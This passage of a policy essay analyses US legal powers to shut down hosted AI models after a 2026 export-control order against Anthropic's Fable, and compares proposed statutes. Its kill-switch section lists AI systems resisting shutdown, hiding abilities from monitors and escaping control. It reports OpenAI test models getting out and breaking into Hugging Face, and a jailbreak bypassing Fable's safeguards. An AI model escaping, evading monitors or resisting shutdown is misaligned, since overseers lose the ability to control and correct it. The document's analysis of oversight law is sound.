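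The older export statute had a similar exclusion, but Congress softened it by stating in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* that it intended the public to have a meaningful opportunity, where practicable, to comment on export regulations. Section 4821 has no such statement. Some experts thought that even the older law went too far. A National Academies study argued that courts could review more export decisions without endangering national security if they kept to nonpolitical questions.

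Congress kept some oversight, but little of it applies to private letters. The president must notify two committees in advance of any change to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but a letter to one company changes no regulation and so doesn't require this notice. Commerce must also report to Congress each year by December 31, so a report on the June order could take more than six months. Section 4817 requires a report to eight committees at least every 180 days on actions taken under it. If Lutnick relied on that section, he had to report the order to them.

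Members of Congress still asked about the order at the July hearing. Kessler told Rep. Pramila Jayapal that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concern. Rep. Gregory Meeks complained that the department increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. The hearing put a responsible official on the record, but only after the models were back online, and it produced no evidence that anyone could check.

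### Other powers the government could try

Another export regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.6, restricts what Americans do rather than what they ship. LawAI explains that Americans and American companies need a licence to "support" certain activities, including the military intelligence of particular countries, and that support includes any service they know may help. When BIS added these controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, it clarified that they apply even if the item involved is outside the export regulations. Commerce could use this rule to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military-intelligence unit without proving that a prompt and reply are an export, but it could not plausibly use the rule to make Anthropic cut off all its users.

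The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. To use it, the president must publicly declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then report to Congress. The Treasury can then block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. The act covers services better than export law does, and Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But because the power is limited to dealings that involve a foreign interest, it gives the president no clear way to cut off American users.

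IEEPA also has an exemption for "informational materials", which protects the flow of books, films and similar material across borders. Legion Legaltech, the company that sued in June, argued that the exemption covers Fable. It helps that argument that a model's answers are mostly text, but the Treasury's sanctions rules protect material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request. Section 4817, which Lutnick cited for the June order, bars Commerce from using that section to control anything the exemption describes. Citing it gave his opponents an argument they might not otherwise have had. It also means that Harvard Law Review is not quite right, in the case of the June order, to treat the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack.

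Presidents have used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, mainly to get companies to make things. Under its first title, the president can order a company to put certain contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities, if this is necessary or appropriate for national defence. LawAI suggests that a president could in theory allocate scarce chips only to AI developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. This would stop a model only indirectly, and it would be an unprecedented use of the act. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the act requires additional findings before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any use now depends on a later extension.

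The act has a better record for getting information. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics questioned whether this was legal in peacetime, though LawAI found their arguments weak. A government that wants evidence before it shuts down a model might find this power to require reports more useful than the power to allocate chips.

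The technology supply-chain rules come from Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019 under IEEPA. They allow Commerce to prohibit deals in technology linked to a "foreign adversary" if the deals pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce has to consult other agencies, notify the parties and let them respond, and it publishes its final prohibitions. This procedure would have given a company much more information than Anthropic received in June. But the rules exist to keep dangerous foreign technology out of the United States, and according to Harvard Law Review, they are a poor basis for restricting what an American company offers to others.

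| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Who must hear of it | Use against a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter, 15 C.F.R. 744.22 | Commerce | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use tied to listed countries | The company | Weak for ordinary use |
| Interim controls, 50 U.S.C. 4817 | Commerce, after an interagency process | Technology essential to national security | The public, for comment; eight committees every 180 days | Weak for ordinary use; exempts informational materials |
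| Limits on "support", 15 C.F.R. 744.6 | Commerce | A service may assist a listed activity, such as certain countries' military intelligence | The company, if Commerce sends a letter | Covers services, but only for listed activities |
| IEEPA | The president, usually through the Treasury | A national emergency over a largely foreign threat | Congress and the public | Covers services to foreigners; exempts informational materials |
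| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or an agency with delegated power | A national defence need, with further findings for civilian markets | The company; Congress through general reports | Indirect and untried |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce, after consulting other agencies | Undue or unacceptable risk linked to a foreign adversary | The parties, then the public | Poor fit for an American developer |

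None of these powers is well suited to ordering an American company to withdraw a model from everyone. The powers that come with public procedures also take longer to use, so an official in a hurry has a reason to choose the private letter.

### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance where the threshold is.

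Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. This limited release comes before the public launch.

The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models, but this disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models. Elsewhere in the order, the president preserved whatever authority agencies already had by law. An executive order could not have taken away Commerce's statutory powers. Lutnick's letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, although a company that read the disclaimer on June 2 could reasonably have been surprised on June 12.

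The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order did not define a covered model or provide new money, and that the review would have gaps if major developers stayed out. Kessler, the official in charge of export control, seemed less worried about developers staying out. Participation is legally voluntary, but when Rep. Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's process.

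The framework was due at the start of August. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep it secret. By then, OpenAI had gone through a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6, and roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. She also cites reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that the government could publish its thresholds for AI while keeping its testing methods secret, as it has long done with controls on encryption and computer hardware.

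The review was still voluntary in mid-November, according to MeriTalk. Two House members had just introduced a bill to make it mandatory. The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

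## The case for executive discretion

Defenders of executive discretion worry less about unreleased models, which can wait for a 30-day review, than about models already on sale. Suppose an intelligence agency learns on a Saturday night that a foreign group is using a hosted model to break into hospital networks. Congress is not sitting, no statute mentions the case, and presenting the evidence in open court would expose the source. Switching the model off at once would deprive customers of a service for a weekend if the report is wrong, but patients may die if officials wait and the report is right. On this view, somebody must be able to act that night without finding a rule first, and that person should work for an elected president, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

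### The theory of emergency discretion

John Locke set out much of this argument in the chapter on prerogative in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He observed that legislatures do not always sit, that they have too many members to move fast, and that no law can provide for every accident. He concluded that the executive keeps a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A shutdown order is similar, since the customers who lose access to the model did not cause the danger.

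Locke attached conditions to this discretion. It fills a gap until the legislature can meet, and the people judge it by whether it served them. If a ruler abuses it, they may limit it by law, which takes away nothing that was rightfully his. Locke also warned that the reigns of good rulers can be the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat their actions as precedent. His argument supports the first night of the June shutdown much better than the eighteenth day, by which time Congress had had ample time to meet.

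Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, went further in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens with the claim that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". Schmitt thought that no law could specify in advance what an extreme emergency would look like or how to respond to it. A constitution could at most say who may act. He concluded that whoever decides that an emergency exists holds the real power. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents in 1934. His record shows the danger of a theory in which nobody can overrule a declaration of emergency, though it doesn't prove him wrong about the limits of rules.

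His point about unforeseeable facts also does not fit the events of June well. When Anthropic released Fable, it warned that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, according to the company statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026). A legislature could have written a rule for jailbreaks in general, even though nobody could have predicted the exact prompt.

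The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the best-known modern defenders of emergency discretion. Ni Aolain, reviewing their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), quotes its opening claim that in national emergencies "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer". They think courts are right to defer because, in the Brennan Center's summary, the executive makes mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, while courts are more likely than usual to strike the wrong balance between security and liberty.

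Posner and Vermeule's argument depends mostly on their claim that courts perform worse in a crisis. Even if officials perform no worse in a crisis than on an ordinary day, that is no reason to drop the ordinary checks on them. Judges would have to get so much worse that their interventions did more harm than good. That is plausible for a judge who has an hour to assess a hacking technique, but less so for one who has a week, the technical reports and experts from both sides.

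Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the aftermath of September 11 with the financial crisis of 2008. It argues that in both cases an alarmed public demanded quick action, and that legislators and judges knew how little they understood, so they could only "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". This is mainly a prediction about what politicians will do, and it could be true even if the results are bad. Posner and Vermeule also concede that Congress gave the Bush administration less than it asked for after September 11.

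Posner later rejected the popular reading of their work as a defence of unlimited presidential power. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, a post about President Trump's first term, he pointed out that Congress had voluntarily delegated most of the president's powers and could, at least formally, take them back. He still preferred action to gridlock, partly because he expected gridlock to lead to bad action eventually. For AI, this means that if Congress can't agree on a shutdown law, agencies may still order shutdowns under whatever older laws they can find.

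### What officials said in 2026

Administration officials defended the June order by saying they had tried to avoid it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks gave the same impression in a post, adding that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved". Officials also thought Anthropic had received fair warning. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to the company that Fable would be the first test of the June 2 executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

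If Anthropic refused to fix a dangerous flaw or withdraw the model, officials had few gentle options left. But they used their last resort about a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. They could still have issued an order that expired after a few days, or one that covered only the kind of request Amazon had tested. An order with an end date would have suited a problem that both sides could easily resolve.

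Officials made a broader democratic argument during the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February, the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a post that TechYes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff* reproduces, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell likewise said that no company would dictate the terms of the department's operational decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* (2026).

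Nobody voted for Anthropic's usage policy, and a country whose army needs a supplier's permission has given that supplier a good deal of power. That is a serious concern, but the Pentagon was a customer arguing over its own use of a product, while the Commerce Department decided in June how everyone else could use one. A government can refuse to let a vendor veto its operations without claiming the power to block the vendor's other customers from using its products.

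Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it "not democratic" for a company to set policy beyond what Congress had passed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that he described a process in which Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. The June order looks weak by that standard, since Lutnick sent a private letter under an act that Congress had not written for AI models. Michael also told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Every government needs some trust of that kind, but it cannot replace an explanation after the event.

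### Why states may take control anyway

In *Locked Down* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks the state will take control of frontier AI however this debate turns out. His argument starts from the state's monopoly on violence. Early states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and later ones absorbed tanks, missiles and supercomputers. In his view, frontier models now threaten the same monopoly because they can attack computer systems and may soon help people make pathogens. Developers can honestly promise only that jailbreaks and theft are unlikely or will take time, which won't satisfy an official responsible for national security.

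He also explains why states could succeed in controlling AI after failing to lock down encryption in the 1990s. Encryption was hard to control, but AI depends on large data centres, heavy investment and the government's goodwill. Officials could even use the best models to watch for rivals trying to catch up.

Leicht still wants limits on officials' discretion. He fears that control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants Congress to pass a law soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and outside evaluators to become good enough that officials cannot claim to be the only experts. If he is right, having no government control over frontier AI isn't a realistic option, which is a problem for opponents of any shutdown power. His argument doesn't settle who in government should hold the power. He also predicts a ratchet, in which officials overreach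 and then give up only part of what they gained. The events of June fit that prediction quite well, since Commerce lifted the controls but Anthropic's promises about future models remained.

### Acting first and explaining within days

Many critics of the June order accept that the executive sometimes has to act first. Mowshowitz called the order's execution absurdly stupid, but he wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026) that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline, given a good reason, and should get some deference if it asserts an emergency. Rozenshtein recalls that Anthropic's chief executive had argued days before the letter that government should be able to block a model that outside testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous.

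So the disagreement is mostly about the days after the order. US law already has a procedure for this in another secret and urgent field. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. The court's judges meet in private and read classified evidence. In an emergency, the government can start without them:

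1. The attorney general has to determine that there is no time to get an order first, and that the facts would justify one.
2. The attorney general, or someone acting for them, tells a judge of the court at the time that the surveillance is starting.
3. The government files a full application as soon as it can, and within seven days at the latest.
4. If the judge refuses, or the seven days pass without an order, the surveillance has to stop. The government then generally can't use what it collected as evidence, and faces tight limits on using information about Americans for anything else.

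These requirements delay the first wiretap by no more than a phone call. Under the same rules, Lutnick could still have sent his letter when he did, at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, and told a judge that evening. By June 19, he would have had to produce Amazon's report and whatever the National Security Agency had found, and the judge could have asked exactly what the agency had confirmed. That hearing would have come a week before Commerce first eased the controls. As it was, users could only guess how long the shutdown would last. Mowshowitz reported that in the first week, prediction markets put the chance of Fable's return by July 1 at about 55 per cent.

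The procedure also answers most of the argument from secrecy, since a judge who is allowed to read the secret evidence can review the order. In one respect, a shutdown is easier to review than a wiretap. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government, because telling the target would defeat the purpose of the wiretap, but a company that has switched off its model already knows about the order and can contest it.

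The comparison is limited because a judge can exclude evidence from an unlawful wiretap but cannot restore a week of service that a customer has lost. Officials who expect a judge to examine their decision may also hesitate when they should act. Emergency deadlines also tend to get longer. Congress originally allowed 24 hours for the wiretap application, then extended this to 72 hours after September 11 and to seven days in 2008.

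Bolder claims of presidential power have included some procedural safeguards. The New Republic's 2023 essay *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that the president could put government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies without waiting for Congress. It recommended regular reports to Congress and an expiry date after one year, neither of which Lutnick included in his June letter. But it also suggested that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied its chief justice in 1861, and a president who accepts that advice could ignore the reports and the expiry date too.

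### What voters can punish

Posner and Vermeule think politics can constrain the president in ways that law cannot. In a passage published by Harvard Law School about their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, Vermeule describes a "plebiscitary, president-centered electoral democracy" in which Congress and the courts play a marginal role. In this system, the president can act freely but has to keep the public's support.

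Voters can reward or punish a decision only if they know about it and the reasons for it. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation when House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18. The suspected Chinese use of Mythos, possibly part of the reason, became public only through an unnamed person who spoke to Albergotti. Voters would have had to guess what the decision was based on. They knew about the order because Anthropic announced it and millions of users noticed. A secret order to cut off a few foreign customers might never have become public.

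The people who made the decision were also hard for voters to hold accountable. Trump is in his second term, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Lutnick was appointed, but the president can dismiss him, so unlike Amodei he answers to an elected official. But a presidential election covers the economy, immigration, wars and everything else in one vote, and few people will base theirs on an export-control letter.

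Defenders can reply that elections are not the only political constraint on a president. Posner and Vermeule offer a good example in George W. Bush, who could not run again in 2008 either. They argue that, after years of defying statutes in the name of security, he deferred to Congress over the bank rescue largely because he had lost popularity and credibility. So a president who will never face voters again still needs other people's cooperation. However, it took about seven years and several disasters for Bush to reach that point.

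In June, the press was the quickest check. Reporters had Lutnick's wording within four days, but Congress got its hearing only after the models were available again. Businesses also had reason to object. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the message to customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quoted a warning that sweeping curbs could push innovation offshore. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

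That pressure may well have shortened the shutdown, but nobody has shown that it did, and the reasons Lutnick gave for lifting the controls were Anthropic's commitments and a new risk assessment. The pressure did not make the government publish its evidence, and no official is known to have faced consequences for the order. It also depended on the order targeting one of the most famous AI companies in the world, with expert allies and hundreds of millions of users. A small developer that received the same letter could expect far less help from reporters, legislators or the markets.

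## The case for a narrow power written by the legislature

The main attraction of a narrow statutory power is that it could guarantee a deadline, a hearing and a judge even to a small developer that received a letter like Lutnick's. Congress would also set the rules before anyone knew which company would receive the next order, making it harder for officials to invent a special standard for a company they disliked.

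Supporters hold this view for different reasons. A statute on AI shutdowns would remove Rozenshtein's doubts about the legal basis of the June letter, and Anthropic had said it would accept such a power only under a statute. Rasser, who works on technology leadership at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, thinks the June order needed a proper procedure even if officials were right about the jailbreak.

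### Amodei's two proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for such a law days before it could have helped his company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on June 10, two days before the letter. Amodei explained in the essay that he had until then mostly supported transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly what form the risks would take, and he thought an early law might create pointless duties while missing the real dangers. The hacking abilities of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

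He now wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Developers of models above a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test those models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. It could not use the power for any other risk, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

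This power is narrow mainly because the list is closed. An official who disliked a model's political slant, or its maker's attitude to the Pentagon, could not block it for that reason. But somebody still has to decide what "unacceptable" means, and here the comparison with aviation is weaker, because aviation regulators can test against decades of engineering standards, while Anthropic conceded two days later that the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak.

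On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a much broader power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full summary of its five principles:

- Frontier companies would assess the risks when they begin training a new model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
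- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

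Regulators would have to follow clear procedures when they blocked a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But the second proposal is broader than the first. It covers models that no customer has ever used, which makes sense if a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In Diario TI's summary, national security also replaces automated research as the fourth item on the list of risks to be tested. Officials cited national security on June 12, and a statute that left the term undefined would allow most of what the closed list was meant to exclude. Amodei also proposed no figures for the levels of ability, so an agency would have to set the most contested part of the standard.

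*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics thought it too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, not just slow it down, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei had already argued that a ban or pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

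### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", according to a December 2026 Axios story, *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit, often to keep competitors out. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that this could happen in AI because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance, and they can influence common standards more easily than new competitors can.

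Anthropic stands to gain from the law Amodei wants. It already does many of the things the law would require, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Amodei acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that people had accused the company of regulatory capture before.

The simplest reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up would not have to follow them until it had grown very large. Some of the rules would also burden the leading company most. A waiting period for much more capable models would mainly hold back the company that has one, and in June officials wanted Anthropic's own models offline. Amodei also wants to keep ordinary civil liability and let states impose stricter rules than Congress does. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask Congress to remove both.

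President Trump objected to the September essay for almost the opposite reason. In a post reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Sacks could both be right, because strict rules could in principle shrink the whole industry and still protect its leaders from newcomers. But a critic making that argument would need to show which rule keeps newcomers out, which is harder to do if the rules apply only above a size threshold.

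Rasser replies that the June shutdown was itself a case of capture. A competitor took a private report to a cabinet secretary, officials judged it behind closed doors, and nobody independent checked it or published a record. He thinks any agency would be better than a system that depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". The competitor, Amazon, is also a large investor in Anthropic, so its motives were less simple than this suggests. His point still holds, because the public had no way to find out what those motives were.

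Neither reply fully answers the worry about standards. Frontier companies know the most about testing frontier models, so a new agency would have to hire their former staff and use their methods. Much therefore depends on who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss the people in charge.

### Rasser's emergency review

Rasser wants Congress to create two things that he thinks people often confuse, an agency that can evaluate a model and a legal power to act on what it finds. An agency without the power would leave officials reaching for export law again, and a power without a good evaluator would produce orders that rest on unchecked claims. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before its release. For a credible and acute threat to a model already on sale, he proposes a faster procedure:

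1. The agency spends up to 72 hours checking the claim.
2. If the claim holds up, the agency issues a temporary order to reduce the risk.
3. An independent evaluator checks the finding.
4. The agency publishes a written determination within 30 days. If it misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The government has the burden of proof throughout, and courts can review its decision. The order also has to fit the problem. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency could require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people with bad intentions, the agency could narrow access and require better logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency could restrict the model temporarily, allow only controlled access and require a fix. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order with a classified review.

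Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, although developers test their own products for months, because the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from the review before release. He notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has conducted more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the center has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while its British counterpart spends roughly ten times as much. Rasser cites one estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. Without that money, the agency would either rush its answer or miss the 72-hour deadline and let the order lapse.

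To keep industry and politicians from controlling the agency, he would write several protections into the statute:

- Its leaders would serve fixed terms that ended at different times.
- It would have to publish unclassified findings.
- Staff would face conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before they could move to industry.
- Several accredited evaluators would compete with one another.
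- Congress would fund it from the budget, with no fees from the companies it reviews.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review it, and its authority would end unless Congress renewed it.

The published findings look most useful to the public, because anyone could compare the reasons given in different cases. The fixed terms are less certain to help, because they protect an official only if the president cannot dismiss that official early, and Rasser does not explain how the statute would prevent this. That omission is serious, since he accepts that the existing center is politically exposed because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will.

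### The June facts under Rasser's rules

If this agency had existed when Amazon found the jailbreak, it would have reviewed Fable before the June 9 launch and known how well the model could hack and how strong its safeguards were. Amazon's chief executive could still have called the Treasury Secretary, but the call would have led to a test, in which the agency's staff entered the same prompt into Fable and other models and compared the results. If the agency had received the report at noon on Friday, June 12, its deadline would have been noon on Monday, June 15, and Fable would have stayed online over the weekend.

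If they had found, as Anthropic later reported, that much weaker models could produce the same output, the agency would have treated this as a narrow jailbreak and ordered a patch and monitoring. Judging by Anthropic's eventual fix, users would have noticed little except some extra refusals during coding.

If the staff had instead confirmed Sacks's account, that the bypass exposed the full hacking abilities of Mythos, they would have found both a high-risk ability and failed safeguards. The agency could then have limited Fable to approved organisations while Anthropic worked on a fix. Lutnick allowed a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 on June 26, so this was practical.

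Neither finding would have justified taking Mythos 5 offline. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, so officials learned nothing new about it from a way around Fable's safeguards. The suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos was a better reason to act, but it was a separate claim about who had access. Under Rasser's rules, the government would have had to present evidence for that claim, in a classified review if necessary.

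His procedure might not have been quicker. With a temporary order on June 15, the agency could have taken until about July 15 to publish its determination, two weeks after the real shutdown ended, so some restriction on Fable could have lasted longer than 18 days. But far fewer people would have lost access, and the government would have had to explain in writing what the National Security Agency had found.

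The procedure also starts with a 72-hour review, which is a long time if somebody is using a model to break into hospital networks. Rasser would allow an emergency order in an acute case, but he does not make clear whether it could come before the review. Congress could easily solve this by copying the rules for emergency wiretaps, which let the government act first.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the best-known of the shutdown bills, H.R. 9917, on July 23. Their bill would let the government order a shutdown, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power and exercise it through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director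 of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement.

According to the US House of Representatives text, the bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These thresholds spare small firms and universities, but if a court applied the revenue test to each model separately, the bill would not cover any brand-new model. Fable, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could probably fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days and then every year. That makes the law more flexible, but it also lets the department change the limits of its own power.

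An order requires a "covered incident", which has to have happened already. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines broadly as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

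Only the second kind requires any harm. A coding agent that hid one failed test from its monitor would technically qualify as the third kind. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts, cut off users, stop the model from answering requests or shut it down completely. The bill describes a longer scale of measures, starting with slowing the model, but the department only has to consider whether to require companies to be able to carry them out.

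A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify that the company had complied. After notice and a hearing, it could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

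The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order to file a case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but that deadline would not limit how long the judges could take. Unlike the export-control act, the bill does not exempt orders from ordinary administrative law, so the judges could presumably consider whether the decision was arbitrary. But the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, so the judges would have less to examine. Only the company could bring a case under the bill, so a customer like the legal technology firm that sued in June would have to find another legal route.

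The worst gaps concern time. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it, so a model could stay offline until the department changed its mind or lost in court. The Secretary would have to report each order and the determination behind it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. It also offers no compensation for a mistaken order.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is strong evidence that voters want companies to be made to build the switch, but weaker evidence of whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it, or on what terms.

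### Two incidents the bill might have missed

In the same announcement, Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to both the June shutdown and the July Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either.

The bill's emergency power would not have applied in June, because it covers misbehavior by AI systems and excludes most misuse by people. People had found a way to get a forbidden answer out of one system, but no system had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or escaped, and nobody had reported deaths or $100 million in damage. An emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred. Evidence of a credible risk appears only in the rules on what companies must be able to do, although one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic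 harm". The bill also does not stop Commerce from using export law, so Lutnick could send the same letter the day after the bill passed.

The Hugging Face case looks much closer to what the sponsors had in mind. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. It announced on July 21 that these were the models that had got out and broken into Hugging Face. The announcement gave the sponsors an example, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked it to the bill. But the announcement is very unlikely to have inspired the bill's wording, because the sponsors' published copy has a drafting date of July 13.

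That may explain an awkward exception in the bill, which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception is sensible because developers should be free to provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without fear of a shutdown order. But OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a structured test. The government would reply that the test ended when the models got out. The bill supports this reply for red-teaming, which it limits to "a controlled environment", but it sets no such limit for other structured testing. Homeland Security could not settle the question by rule, because its duty to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

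OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model had no outside customers or revenue. It could add that this was not a loss-of-control incident, which requires a goal that the developer did not intend. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that some researchers thought the models were working on a goal that humans had set. The government could answer that breaking into another company was not part of the assignment. It might well win, but an emergency power should not depend on an argument like this.

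Another weakness is that a company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so under the bill it could have waited until day 19 to tell anyone in government. Congress could fix most of these weaknesses by ending the testing exception as soon as a model affects outside systems and requiring a first report within hours.

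### The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act

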